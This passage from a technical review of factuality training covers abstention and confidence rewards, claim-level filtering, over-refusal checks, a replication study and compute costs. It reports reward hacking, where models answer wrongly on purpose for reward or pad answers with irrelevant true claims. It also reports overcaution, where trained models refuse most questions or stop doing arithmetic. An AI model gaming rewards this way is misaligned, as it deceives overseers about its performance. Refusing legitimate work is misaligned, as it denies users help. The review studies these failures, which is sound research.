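For a given answer, all three formulas give the highest average reward when the stated confidence equals $p$. Under RLCR, a model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if its stated confidence is 0.7, and 0.40 if its stated confidence is 1.

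The reward formulas in SaySelf, Rewarding Doubt and RLCR differ in which answers they encourage. In the first two, a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns the maximum reward, which is 1 in SaySelf and 0 in Rewarding Doubt. This is harmless if training adjusts only the confidence, but if training can also change the answer, the model can maximize its reward by answering wrongly on purpose. RLCR removes this incentive by adding a point for correctness, so a deliberately wrong answer earns nothing.

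Wei and colleagues object that a model that always answers will still state falsehoods, however accurate its confidence. Its output would still contain them, but a program could hide any answer whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold. Whether this would work better than training the model to abstain depends on how accurate the stated confidence is on new questions. The TruthRL experiments don't include any of the three methods, so they don't provide this comparison.

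### Leaving single claims out of a long answer

Writing a biography involves many separate decisions about what to state. Suppose a model could include three independent claims, which have a 95%, 70% and 30% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is only about 20%, so a model that must include them all or abstain should abstain if its confidence threshold is 50%. If it can decide claim by claim, it keeps the first two and leaves out the third.

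Training on short questions doesn't teach this finer choice very well. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to abstain on short questions, it also refused to write roughly 30% of biographies. Their other model, MiMo-7B, refused roughly 20%.

Calibration-Aware Generation, the method in *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026), lets a model think through uncertain claims and then leave them out of its answer. The training data comes from the model's own output:

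1. The model reasons about a question and writes a long answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning.
3. A program labels each step reliable or unreliable, depending on the share of its claims that have support.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what the reliable steps support and removing or softening the rest.
5. The model learns by supervised fine-tuning to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer together.

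After this training, the model writes the labels itself without needing search. A smaller model can also go through a second stage, where it writes its own answers and learns to match a larger trained model's predictions for each token.

The paper justifies the labels with the same threshold argument, applied to one step at a time. If including a true step gains $u_1$ and including a false one loses $u_2$, a step is worth including when its chance of being true is at least $u_2/(u_1+u_2)$. If the estimate of that chance is off by at most $\epsilon$, the expected loss per step is at most $(u_1+u_2)\,\epsilon$. In practice, the researchers chose the cut-off by trying several values.

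The results below are average $F_1@K$ scores over five benchmarks of long answers:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Abstaining on whole answers | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| With the second stage | 70.6 | – | – |

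Abstaining on whole answers scores very low, partly because $F_1@K$ is zero for every refusal, even when the model knew nothing about the subject. The gains over the two GRPO methods are fairer evidence because all of these models still write answers.

The labels seem to control what the model writes. Answers grew longer when the researchers switched unreliable labels to reliable ones, and shorter when they did the reverse. Training on the rewritten answers without the labels worked less well. Qwen3-14B scored 48.1 on biographies without labels and 54.7 with them.

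The drawback is that answers became 56% to 63% shorter for the three Qwen models, although the reasoning before them shrank by only 3% to 13%. The improved $F_1@K$ suggests that much of the deleted text was wrong or uninformative. But recall at $K$ stops rising once an answer has $K$ supported claims, so the score doesn't measure the loss of true claims beyond that number.

### Detecting excessive refusal

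The main objection to these methods is that a model can reduce its errors by refusing to answer too often. Neither an error rate alone nor a test made up of unanswerable questions can reveal this. A simple safeguard is to compare the model with one that refuses everything, which scores zero on TruthRL's measure of correct minus wrong answers. Every method, including TruthRL, scored below zero without retrieval on MuSiQue, a set of difficult multi-step questions. TruthRL did beat total refusal on average across the four question sets, scoring 10.5 with Llama and 5.7 with Qwen.

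Training a model to abstain can reduce the number of questions it answers correctly. On CRAG with retrieval, TruthRL abstained on 24.0% of questions and got 3.7 points fewer right than the model trained with GRPO for accuracy alone, which almost never abstained. Roughly 15% of the abstentions therefore replaced a correct answer, well under the 50% at which answering would have been the better choice. Wei and colleagues also report that TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method answered correctly, while SFT and accuracy-only GRPO answered nearly all of them wrongly.

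A more direct test is to tell the trained model to guess and check whether it was withholding correct answers. The Binary RAR paper uses this test to show that its model kept its knowledge. On GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question, about a fifth of the model's abstentions had replaced a correct answer, which is no more than blind guessing would get right.

Refusal can also spread to tasks the model could do before fine-tuning. On school mathematics, which none of the TruthRL experiments trained on, the original Llama model got 83.0% right and TruthRL got 84.6%, with abstentions rising only from 0.7% to 2.7%. R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of these problems and got 2.4% right. Plain SFT got only 16.3% right, so fine-tuning on short factual answers had probably stopped the model from working through the problems step by step. If so, R-Tuning's refusals made sense given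 the model's reduced ability, but users would still see only that it had stopped doing arithmetic.

A faulty verifier can also cause a collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, TruthRL refused nearly all CRAG questions, getting 3.6% wrong and none right. The threshold formula may explain this. If a check recognises only a share $s$ of correct answers, perhaps because it requires the exact wording, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when $p$ is above $1/(2s)$. If the check misses half of all correct answers, even a model that is always right does no better by answering than by refusing.

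Some errors call for better recall rather than refusal. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) located the false steps in the reasoning of two Qwen3-4B models and turned each into a separate question. In nearly 70% of the cases with a hallucination, the models answered that question correctly, so they had the fact but got it wrong during a long chain of reasoning. Training them to abstain on such questions would hide knowledge they have. Hu and colleagues instead reward reasoning steps that agree with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

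A model trained to abstain can also answer when it should decline. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question has no answer. When they removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation.

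## Measuring the gain and checking that it replicates

The researchers who proposed the methods measured nearly all the gains in the previous sections themselves, and each team chose its own models, questions and scoring. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce five of the methods, and none reproduced in full. How much this counts against the methods depends partly on what a sound evaluation involves.

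### What a sound evaluation involves

The test should include questions from a dataset not used in training. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B on three sets of short questions, then tested it on held-out questions from those sets and on a fourth set, WebQuestions. The main measure was the share of questions within the model's knowledge that it answered correctly. FAITH scored 74.3% on held-out questions from the three training sets, compared with 61.5% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On WebQuestions the scores were 68.0% and 66.5%, so most of the advantage disappeared.

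Papers need to report precision alongside the numbers of supported and unsupported claims, because a model can raise its precision by writing less. Precision also depends on how empty answers are scored. Amatya and colleagues scored answers without any claims as zero, which gave their FAITH model a precision of 10% on one test. Excluding those answers would have raised it to 78%.

Claim counts don't measure whether an answer addresses the question. To check that, researchers can filter out irrelevant claims or have a judge compare the trained model's whole answers with its answers from before the training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran this comparison on the same fact-seeking questions they used to measure precision. For FLAME, Lin and colleagues ran it on general instructions, which can also reveal whether the model got worse at requests that need no facts. Tests of unrelated abilities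 such as coding and mathematics check for damage more widely, and Chen, Asai and colleagues included several among their ten tests for Binary RAR.

The verifier and judge used for testing should be different from the ones that supplied the reward in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B extract and check claims during training, but tested with VeriScore's original models. Llama 3.1 8B judged relevance in training, and GPT-4o judged helpfulness in the tests. Changing models guards against a model learning the quirks of one verifier, but not against flaws in the scoring procedure. If VeriScore gives credit for true but irrelevant claims, it does so whichever model runs it.

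People can catch such problems, but checking by hand is slow and expensive. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per answer. In another study from Meta, annotators took about 12 minutes per sentence, so 100 sentences from one model took 20 hours. Even a small sample is useful if it includes answers from before and after training, because a verifier that overrates the trained model's style will disagree with people more often about the new answers.

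Small gains also need a statistical test on answers to the same prompts. When Amatya and colleagues scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.5 points. Training involves randomness too, so a gain from a single run may be partly luck.

### The main prompt sets

Researchers mostly draw their long-answer prompts from four sets. The last column gives the precision of an untrained Llama 3.1 8B in the tests by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues:

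| Prompt set | Prompts in that test | Source | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 183 | Names from Wikipedia | 25.9% |
| LongFact | 250 | Questions written by GPT-4 | 60.0% |
| FactBench, hard tier | 532 | Real chatbot users | 53.3% |
| FACTORY, hard split | 421 | Model-written questions, checked by people | 22.2% |

The Biography prompts all have the form "Tell me a bio of" someone, so they test a model's recall of facts about people, many of them obscure. The answers are easy to check, but the prompts cover only one kind of request.

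LongFact is broader, with 2,280 questions on 38 topics, though researchers usually use a standard sample of 250. Nobody checked the questions by hand. In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found one about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed. LongFact may also be too easy for strong models. When given retrieved passages, most of the leading models tested in 2025 had a precision above 90%.

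Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, wanted prompts that people really send. They started from a collection of a million chatbot conversations, kept questions that a web search could check and that seemed widely useful, and chose the 1,000 whose answers scored worst for hallucination. Their "hallucination score" is not the usual share of unsupported claims:

$$H=\frac{U+0.5\,D}{\sqrt V},$$

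where $V$ is the number of verifiable statements in an answer, $U$ the number that the evidence fails to support and $D$ the number it cannot settle. An answer with 16 verifiable statements, 2 unsupported and 4 unsettled, scores 1. An answer four times as long with the same proportions scores 2, so the score penalises length as well as inaccuracy.

Real users also seem to ask for opinions. Chen, Li and colleagues found words such as "best" or "top" in 16% of FactBench's hard prompts. In one prompt, a user asks for the strongest countries in the game *Civilization 5*. A verifier may find no evidence for or against such an answer, which lowers the model's precision without revealing a factual error.

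For FACTORY, Chen, Li and colleagues had language models write questions from Wikipedia topics and kept those on which Llama models had a precision below 60%. Human annotators then rejected or rewrote questions that were ambiguous, unanswerable or likely to go out of date, which left 10,156 questions. The hard split contains 421 questions on which Claude and GPT models had a precision of about 50%. A typical question asks what challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC, and how the team did in the league and cups.

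Human checkers, again with retrieved passages, put the precision of six leading models at about 75% on FACTORY and 60% on its hard split. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report the hard-split precision as 40%, apparently confusing it with the share of unsupported claims. The hard questions are difficult partly because they require rare knowledge. When Chen, Li and colleagues replaced them with general questions about the people and things they mention, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, but still worse than on the older prompt sets.

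None of the four sets lists the facts a good answer should contain. *VeriFact* (2025) introduces FactRBench, which supplies reference facts and so can measure true recall. It includes 649 prompts from FactBench, selected after removing questions with too many acceptable answers, such as one asking for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo.

### Five methods in their original setups

Amatya and colleagues chose FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the online method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. The original papers share no base model or test set, so the team first tried to repeat each experiment as published, using the original code, data and trained models where available.

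FAITH tries to make a model answer in line with what it knows. The model answers each training question six times. If any answer is right, it counts as having the knowledge, and if all six have the same meaning, it counts as "honest". These two tests give four *knowledge states*, which the method describes in words in the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, PPO trains the model with the reward

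$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer is correct}]+u(s),$$

where $u(s)$ is +2, +1, −1 or −2 depending on the knowledge state $s$. When the trained model is in use, one extra model predicts the state and another corrects the answer using Wikipedia passages.

As written, $u(s)$ depends only on the question, so it adds the same amount to every answer and doesn't train the model to choose "I don't know" over a guess. The supervised stage doesn't teach refusal either, since its target is always the correct answer.

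The table compares published results with the reproduction. For FAITH, it gives the gain from PPO alone, because the team lacked what it needed to train the correcting model.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography precision compared with standard training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, F1@100, retrained Gemma 2B | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
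| KnowRL, SimpleQA accuracy when it answers, released model | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO, supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH, correct answers to "known" questions | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

When Amatya and colleagues replicated FLAME, it made a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 more accurate, as Lin and colleagues had reported, but the replication did not support their claim that it does so without reducing helpfulness. Lin and colleagues had not released their code or reward models, and the version of GPT-4 they used as a judge was no longer available. Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes for all of these, and cannot tell how much the substitutes contributed to the lower win rate.

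FactAlign's released Llama 3 model gives the best evidence of a real gain. On 190 prompts, unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The retrained Gemma model got worse, but the replication team had left out the ordinary preference data, and the original paper also found no gain without it. The team also used a newly generated version of LongFact, and the same model's scores on the new and original versions differed by about 19 points. A score from one paper therefore can't serve as the baseline for another, even when their benchmarks have the same name.

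The released KnowRL model reproduced the published gain on SimpleQA, but the gain is misleading. Before training, the model attempted 449 of 500 questions and got nine right. Afterwards it attempted 35 and got two right, so its accuracy on attempted questions nearly tripled even though it gave fewer correct answers.

The training was also fragile. KnowRL's released settings use a learning rate ten times the one in the paper, and every run at that rate ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions, as did runs that skipped the supervised stage. With the full recipe at the paper's learning rate, the model refused about 0.2% of questions. The released model refuses 93%, which is closer to the failed runs than to the successful one, although its rate was measured on different questions.

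For FactGRPO, the team ran 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number. The reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. This result is weak evidence of what the full training would do.

FAITH's PPO stage clearly improved results on two of the four question sets. Although FAITH classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in each set as outside the model's knowledge, the retrained model almost never refused, as would be expected with a reward that doesn't favour refusing.

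### One model and one set of tests

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed. Each model wrote biographies and responded to Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions from AlpacaEval. Each also answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions. They used VeriScore to check the long answers and GPT-4o to grade the short ones.

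The table averages precision over answers, so it differs from total supported claims divided by total claims. The shares of wrong answers follow from the reported accuracy and abstention rates.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Biographies: supported / all claims | Biographies: precision | Alpaca-Fact: precision | SimpleQA: correct / wrong | TruthfulQA: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 / 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 3.4% / 15.4% | 41.6% / 47.6% |
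| FLAME | 10.6 / 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 3.2% / 11.7% | 42.4% / 46.8% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 / 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 3.2% / 15.5% | 43.5% / 45.4% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 / 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% | 3.2% / 14.6% | 40.3% / 47.3% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 / 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% | 5.2% / 53.4% | 23.1% / 40.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 / 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% | 4.9% / 95.1% | 17.0% / 80.1% |

No method significantly beat the untrained model overall. Two methods made significant gains, both on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH's precision was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model, but its biographies averaged three words. FactGRPO's F1@20 was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model, but this gain is small and isn't significant when measured with F1@23.

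Some results were clearly worse. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 18 points with FactGRPO and 25 points with FAITH. On SimpleQA, the untrained model abstained on 81% of questions, while the FactGRPO model abstained on only 41%. The FactGRPO model got slightly more questions right, but its wrong answers more than tripled. FactGRPO was meant to make long answers more accurate, but it also made the model guess far more often on short ones. Most of this change came from the supervised stage, since the abstention rate had already fallen to 42% before reinforcement learning.

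On the short questions, the step after supervised fine-tuning changed accuracy by less than a point for every method tested at both stages. On long answers, it changed precision and F1@K by less than three points. Online and offline training did about equally well, but the training was too limited to show which is better.

### Rewards for length, format and brevity

Amatya and colleagues argue that the rewards favour the wrong things. FactGRPO's reward credits any supported claim, whatever its subject. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one version of the model said it had no information, then described what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 on the factuality term. An answer about Rangi Te Kanawa switched to the similarly named soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. Both examples come from a first run without the relevance term, but that term can add only 0.1, too little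 to outweigh such scores.

These examples show that the reward can favour irrelevant claims, but not that training made such claims more common. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that write at length. Removing them lowered precision on biographies by 7 points for the untrained model and 4 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, precision fell by 13 points for the untrained model and 15 for FactGRPO. Across all the models that wrote long answers, the drop was between 4 and 15 points, some of it due to the filter's mistakes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models learn to exploit this reward. When they left the relevance term out of the reward, their judge preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's.

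The KnowRL and FAITH rewards assume short questions with a known answer. KnowRL's fact check looks up Wikipedia articles by title, but ordinary requests don't come with a title. On prompts without one, only the part of the reward for a correct answer or a refusal still varied, and the model's answers grew longer and less precise. FAITH's short answers came mainly from the supervised stage, where every target was a short answer, rather than from the reward. Biographies fell from 274 words to three in that stage, and PPO left them at three.

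Testing FAITH on biographies is not entirely fair, because the FAITH paper defines its task as giving short answers to factual questions. Amatya and colleagues point out, however, that Dong and colleagues present it as a general method for factuality. FAITH's 95% error rate on SimpleQA is stronger evidence against the method, because SimpleQA contains the kind of questions FAITH was designed for.

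The choice of evidence and judge also affected the results. When the team checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. Replacing GPT-4o as the judge with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA. The large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH remained, but a difference of a few points could easily depend on the judge.

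### How much the reproduction settles

The comparison uses a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the team trained each method once, with small adapters and less computation than the original papers used. It kept the original learning rate for FactGRPO, although adapters usually need a higher one than full fine-tuning. FLAME depends on training a model on its own answers, but in this comparison many of the training answers came from Llama 2 70B.

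Some of the training also seems not to have raised the reward it was meant to increase. When the team scored the models' answers with each method's own reward, FLAME's gave the untrained model higher scores than the FLAME model, and KnowRL's showed almost no difference between the untrained and trained models. If the training didn't raise the reward, these experiments can't show what effect a higher reward would have.

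Short training doesn't fully explain the difference in results. In the original work, FactGRPO's supervised stage alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 training examples and found almost no change, from 35.1% to 35.3%. The adapter could be responsible. Differences in the test could be too, since even the untrained model scored about nine points higher than in the original paper.

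The reproduction is therefore good evidence that a developer who follows these papers on a modest budget shouldn't expect the published gains, but weaker evidence against the methods at full scale. The team asked all five papers' authors about discrepancies, and only FAITH's had replied by publication. They supplied the data for the correcting model but confirmed that its settings for Llama 3 were lost.

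### Evidence from other teams

Binary RAR and TruthRL were not among the five. Other researchers have partly checked some methods by training them as baselines for their own. For example, when Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the VeriScore reward, its hallucination rate on long answers fell by 21 points, close to the 23 that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported for Llama. This supports the central claim that online training can make long answers much more precise.

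*Only Say What You Know* reports a less favourable result. The VeriScore reward and Binary RAR both clearly raised the average F1@K of Llama 3.1 8B but changed it by less than two points for the three Qwen3 models.

For Binary RAR, this is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where Qwen3-8B kept almost all its correct claims about people and dropped about three quarters of the false ones. With $K$ at 26, VeriScore's original value for biographies, those counts imply that F1@K rose by roughly 12 points, compared with 0.15 in the new test. The training data and settings may have differed, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. Still, the result suggests that Binary RAR's gains depend on details of the setup.

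In their comparison for Mask-DPO, Gu and colleagues also found that Tian and colleagues' preference-training method produced a gain of nearly eight points on biographies. The evidence for TruthRL appears to come only from the team that developed it.

### Signs that a reported gain is not real

A reader should be suspicious of a reported gain in any of these cases:

- The number of correct answers or supported claims is missing, or it fell.
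- The model refuses far more often, and the metric leaves refusals out.
- One verifier both supplied the reward and measured the result, and nobody checked a sample by hand.
- The answers score higher, but a judge prefers those of the untrained model.
- The gain shrinks sharply on questions from a different source.
- The gain depends on a particular $K$, judge or source of evidence.
- The baseline score comes from another paper.
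- The improvement is no larger than the difference between two scorings of the same model.

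## Estimating the compute, data and money needed

In factuality training, scoring the answers often takes more time and money than generating them or updating the weights. Rajendhran and colleagues report that checking an average answer of 14 sentences with VeriScore takes about 100 seconds and requires 14 calls to the model that extracts claims, 23 web searches and 23 calls to the verifier. A modern GPU can update an 8-billion-parameter model on the same answer in well under a second.

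The methods need little outside data, because the model writes its own answers and a program labels them. What grows is the number of answers to score. The table compares the biography experiment of Tian and colleagues, the factual reasoning experiments of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and the Binary RAR run of Chen, Asai and colleagues:

| Training data | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Answers scored |
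|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, DPO | 296 | 10 | 2,960 |
| Factual reasoning, SFT | 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 |
| Factual reasoning, DPO | 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 |
| Factual reasoning, GRPO | 4,000 | 4 | 16,000 |
| Binary RAR | 32,000, with repeats | 8 | 256,000 |

Online training can need fewer scores than offline training. The GRPO run used fewer than half as many as the DPO set. But a developer can score an offline set at any time on whatever hardware is free, while in online training the scores usually have to be ready before the next update can run. Chen, Asai and colleagues warn that computing the reward can easily become the bottleneck.

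### Paying people to check answers

Min and colleagues paid freelance fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour, which came to about $4 per answer. At that price, checking the 16,000 answers in the GRPO run would cost $64,000, and checking Binary RAR's 256,000 would cost over $1 million. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), annotators earned $2 for a paragraph with about 21 facts. That is close to 10 cents per fact, at the low end of what Min and colleagues paid, so the price per text was lower mostly because the texts were shorter.

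Automatic checkers are much cheaper than human ones. This table estimates the cost of checking 16,000 answers, using the costs per answer that Zhao and colleagues measured in 2025. The estimate of human time uses Tian and colleagues' figure of about nine minutes per biography.

| Checker | Cost per answer | Cost of 16,000 | Time, one answer after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $4.00 | $64,000 | 2,400 hours |
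| SAFE | $0.493 | $7,900 | 7,650 hours |
| BAFE | $0.067 | $1,070 | 1,910 hours |
| FActScore | $0.021 | $340 | 180 hours |

SAFE is slower than a person when run in sequence. FActScore is the fastest and cheapest, but it agreed with people least often. Human checking makes more sense for evaluation, where a sample of 200 answers would cost $800.

### Confidence scores instead of documents

Tian and colleagues' confidence method required generating about 1.5 million short answers for their 2,960 training biographies. The biographies had about 26 claims each, or 77,000 in total, and the method uses 20 answers per claim.

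The total cost is low because each answer is only a few words long. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a price of $2.40 an hour in early 2026 for an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. If one H200 completed 50 short answers a second, the job would take under nine hours and cost about $20, plus the fees for using GPT-3.5 to prepare the questions. Checking the same biographies with FActScore would cost about $60 at Zhao and colleagues' rate. Both amounts are small, so the main reason to use confidence scores is a lack of good documents to check against.

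Tian and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that skips GPT-3.5. It picks out names and other key phrases in the answer and has the model regenerate them. With 12 resamples in both versions, the cheaper version had a precision of 69.3% on biographies, compared with 84.0% for the version that uses full claims. On medical questions, both reached 67.3%.

### The budget for online training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say the original VeriScore takes two minutes to check an answer. At that rate, checking 16,000 answers in sequence would take 533 hours, or 22 days. Their faster version takes less than five seconds per answer, which would reduce the total to about 22 hours.

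The speed depends on a lot of hardware. The team used 72 H100s, the model before the H200:

- 32 ran eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which extracted and verified claims.
- 32 updated the weights.
- 8 generated answers.

The verifier therefore needed as many GPUs as the training itself. The weight updates used 8 GPUs in the supervised stage and 16 in DPO.

If scoring limits the speed of the run and the verifier handles one answer at a time, the run takes 1,600 GPU-hours. That costs about $3,800 at $2.40 an hour, probably a slight overestimate because H100s usually rent for less than H200s. The 40 GPUs that don't run the verifier account for $2,100 of this. Renting just those 40 GPUs for the 533 hours needed by the original VeriScore would have cost about $51,000.

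Web searches can cost more than the GPUs. The models in this experiment made about 40 claims per answer when tested, and VeriScore searches once per claim, so 16,000 answers need about 640,000 searches. At the $35 per thousand that Google charged for searches through Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2026, those would cost $22,400. Other search services are much cheaper. SAFE runs five searches per claim, and Zhao and colleagues paid 49 cents per answer in total to run it. Even if each answer had only 20 claims, that is less than $5 per thousand searches. At $5, the 640,000 searches would cost $3,200.

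### What faster scoring gives up

Most of the speed-up in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' version comes from doing the same work in parallel. The program sends all the sentences to the extractor together, then all the claims to the verifier, and runs searches without waiting for each one to finish. This need not change any verdict, but the number of claims and searches stays the same, and the developer needs many GPUs at once.

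Caching documents reduces the work. Chen, Asai and colleagues ran one Google search per prompt and reused up to ten stored pages for every answer to that prompt. If the run went through its prompts four times, the maximum they report, it needed about 8,000 searches. Searching for every claim in 256,000 answers would take millions. But the cache has narrower coverage, and the team also discarded prompts with fewer than three pages, which probably removed many obscure subjects.

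Binary RAR saves more compute by checking each answer in one verifier pass. With four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100s, it processed two to four times as many answers as claim-by-claim checking, depending on their length. However, it doesn't count supported and unsupported claims, so it can't supply a reward for precision or detail.

VeriFastScore, the single-pass model from Rajendhran and colleagues, still produces a list of claims. It searches once per sentence, or 14 times instead of 23 for an average answer, and is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall. But it gave the same verdict on only 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict on 18%, and missed 15%. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.94 across models but only 0.80 across single answers, and training depends on the scores of single answers.

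Another saving is to search a fixed collection. *FactAlign* uses Wikipedia instead of Google partly to reduce cost, and accepts narrower coverage in return.

Prasad and colleagues replace the checker during training with *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro label claims and corrections using web search, then trained the probes to predict those labels. When a probe flags a claim, their model, Gemma 3 12B, keeps, retracts or corrects it, and other probes score the response. The first 300 training steps needed 9.8 million scores. Using one Gemini search for each would have cost $344,064, while the probes took 12.43 hours on 128 H200s, which cost $3,818.

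The comparison leaves out Gemini's charges for generating text, which would widen the gap, and the cost of labelling the probes' training data, which would narrow it. The probes caught only 56% of the false claims in the final tests. Still, they worked better than another cheap option, asking Gemma to grade its own corrections. When the team trained on such grades in an earlier version of the project, the model hallucinated more.

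### Training once or checking every answer

A developer who trains the model pays for scoring once. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and check every answer before a user sees it. Suppose training scores $n$ answers at a cost of $s$ each, everything else in training costs $U$, and checking an answer at the time of use costs $c$. Training becomes the cheaper choice after

$$N^*=\frac{n\,s+U}{c}$$

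answers. If the developer would use the same checker in both cases, then $s=c$ and the formula becomes $N^*=n+U/c$. Training then can't pay for itself until the model has answered at least as many questions as the number of answers scored in training.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' full recipe involves scoring 46,000 answers, 30,000 of them in the supervised stage. The example below assumes that each answer needs 40 searches and five seconds on the 32 verifier GPUs. The GPU time costs 11 cents per answer. The example also includes $2,100 for the other 40 GPUs but leaves out the supervised stage's own GPUs, which cost much less.

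| | Searches at $35 per thousand | Searches at $5 per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one answer | $1.51 | $0.31 |
| Scoring 46,000 answers | $69,300 | $14,100 |
| Total training cost | $71,400 | $16,200 |
| Break-even | 47,000 answers | 53,000 answers |

The price of a search changes the total cost more than fourfold but barely affects the break-even point, because it raises the cost of both options. A service that answers 10,000 factual questions a day would break even within a week in either case. Break-even comes much later if a cheaper checker is good enough at the time of use. With BAFE at 6.7 cents per answer, the $16,200 training run would pay for itself only after about 240,000 answers.

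These figures assume that the first run succeeds. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with five versions of their reward, which required scoring 80,000 answers in the online stage alone. Counting all five runs raises the break-even point with $5 searches from 53,000 answers to about 145,000. Testing adds to the cost, because their six benchmarks contain 1,768 prompts. Evaluating one model on them with the original VeriScore would take 59 hours if the answers were scored one at a time, though they split the work across several GPUs. A developer who moves to a new base model also has to pay for training again.

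The formula compares costs but doesn't account for results. The model trained by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues still made about 11 unsupported claims per answer, and checking answers at the time of use could catch some of them. But checking makes the user wait, from a few seconds with 32 GPUs to almost half an hour with SAFE, and correcting the errors costs extra.

Prasad and colleagues' experiment combines the two approaches. With probes used to detect errors, the untrained model's hallucinations fell by about 31%, and with training as well, they fell by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer initial errors. The other 48 came from retractions and corrections at the time of use. For each of these, the model wrote 32 candidates and the probes helped choose one. A developer who trained this model and then switched off the checking would keep about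 a sixth of the improvement. Methods that reward the answer itself should keep more, since this training rewarded only the corrections.

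## Who can use these methods, and what users of closed APIs can do instead

Developers have their models' weights, so they can choose between training a model and checking its answers. Most people reach the strongest models through a *closed API*, a paid service that returns a model's text but keeps its weights private. Others download the weights of an open model, and some companies pay for *hosted fine-tuning*, in which the customer uploads training data and the provider trains the model.

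### What each kind of access allows

Scoring answers requires only text, as does Tian and colleagues' confidence method, which asks a model the same question 20 times and counts the matching replies. Wu and colleagues' method for finding uncertain claims also needs the probability of each token, and the probes Prasad and colleagues use need the model's internal activations. SFT, DPO and GRPO need gradients, the numbers a training program uses to adjust each weight. Someone then has to run the changed model for its users.

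| Access | Token probabilities | Gradients | Running the changed model | Methods available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | All |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the licence allows | All |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Provider computes them | Provider computes them | On the provider's servers | SFT, sometimes DPO or reinforcement learning |
| Text-only API | No | No | No | Sampling and scoring |

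People using open-weight models can use any of these methods that their budget allows, though Amatya and colleagues found no significant overall gain from their low-budget runs.

### Why text output is not enough

The gradient of the DPO loss contains the piece that a text-only user lacks. Write $m$ for the margin by which the policy favours the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$. Then

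$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\Big].$$

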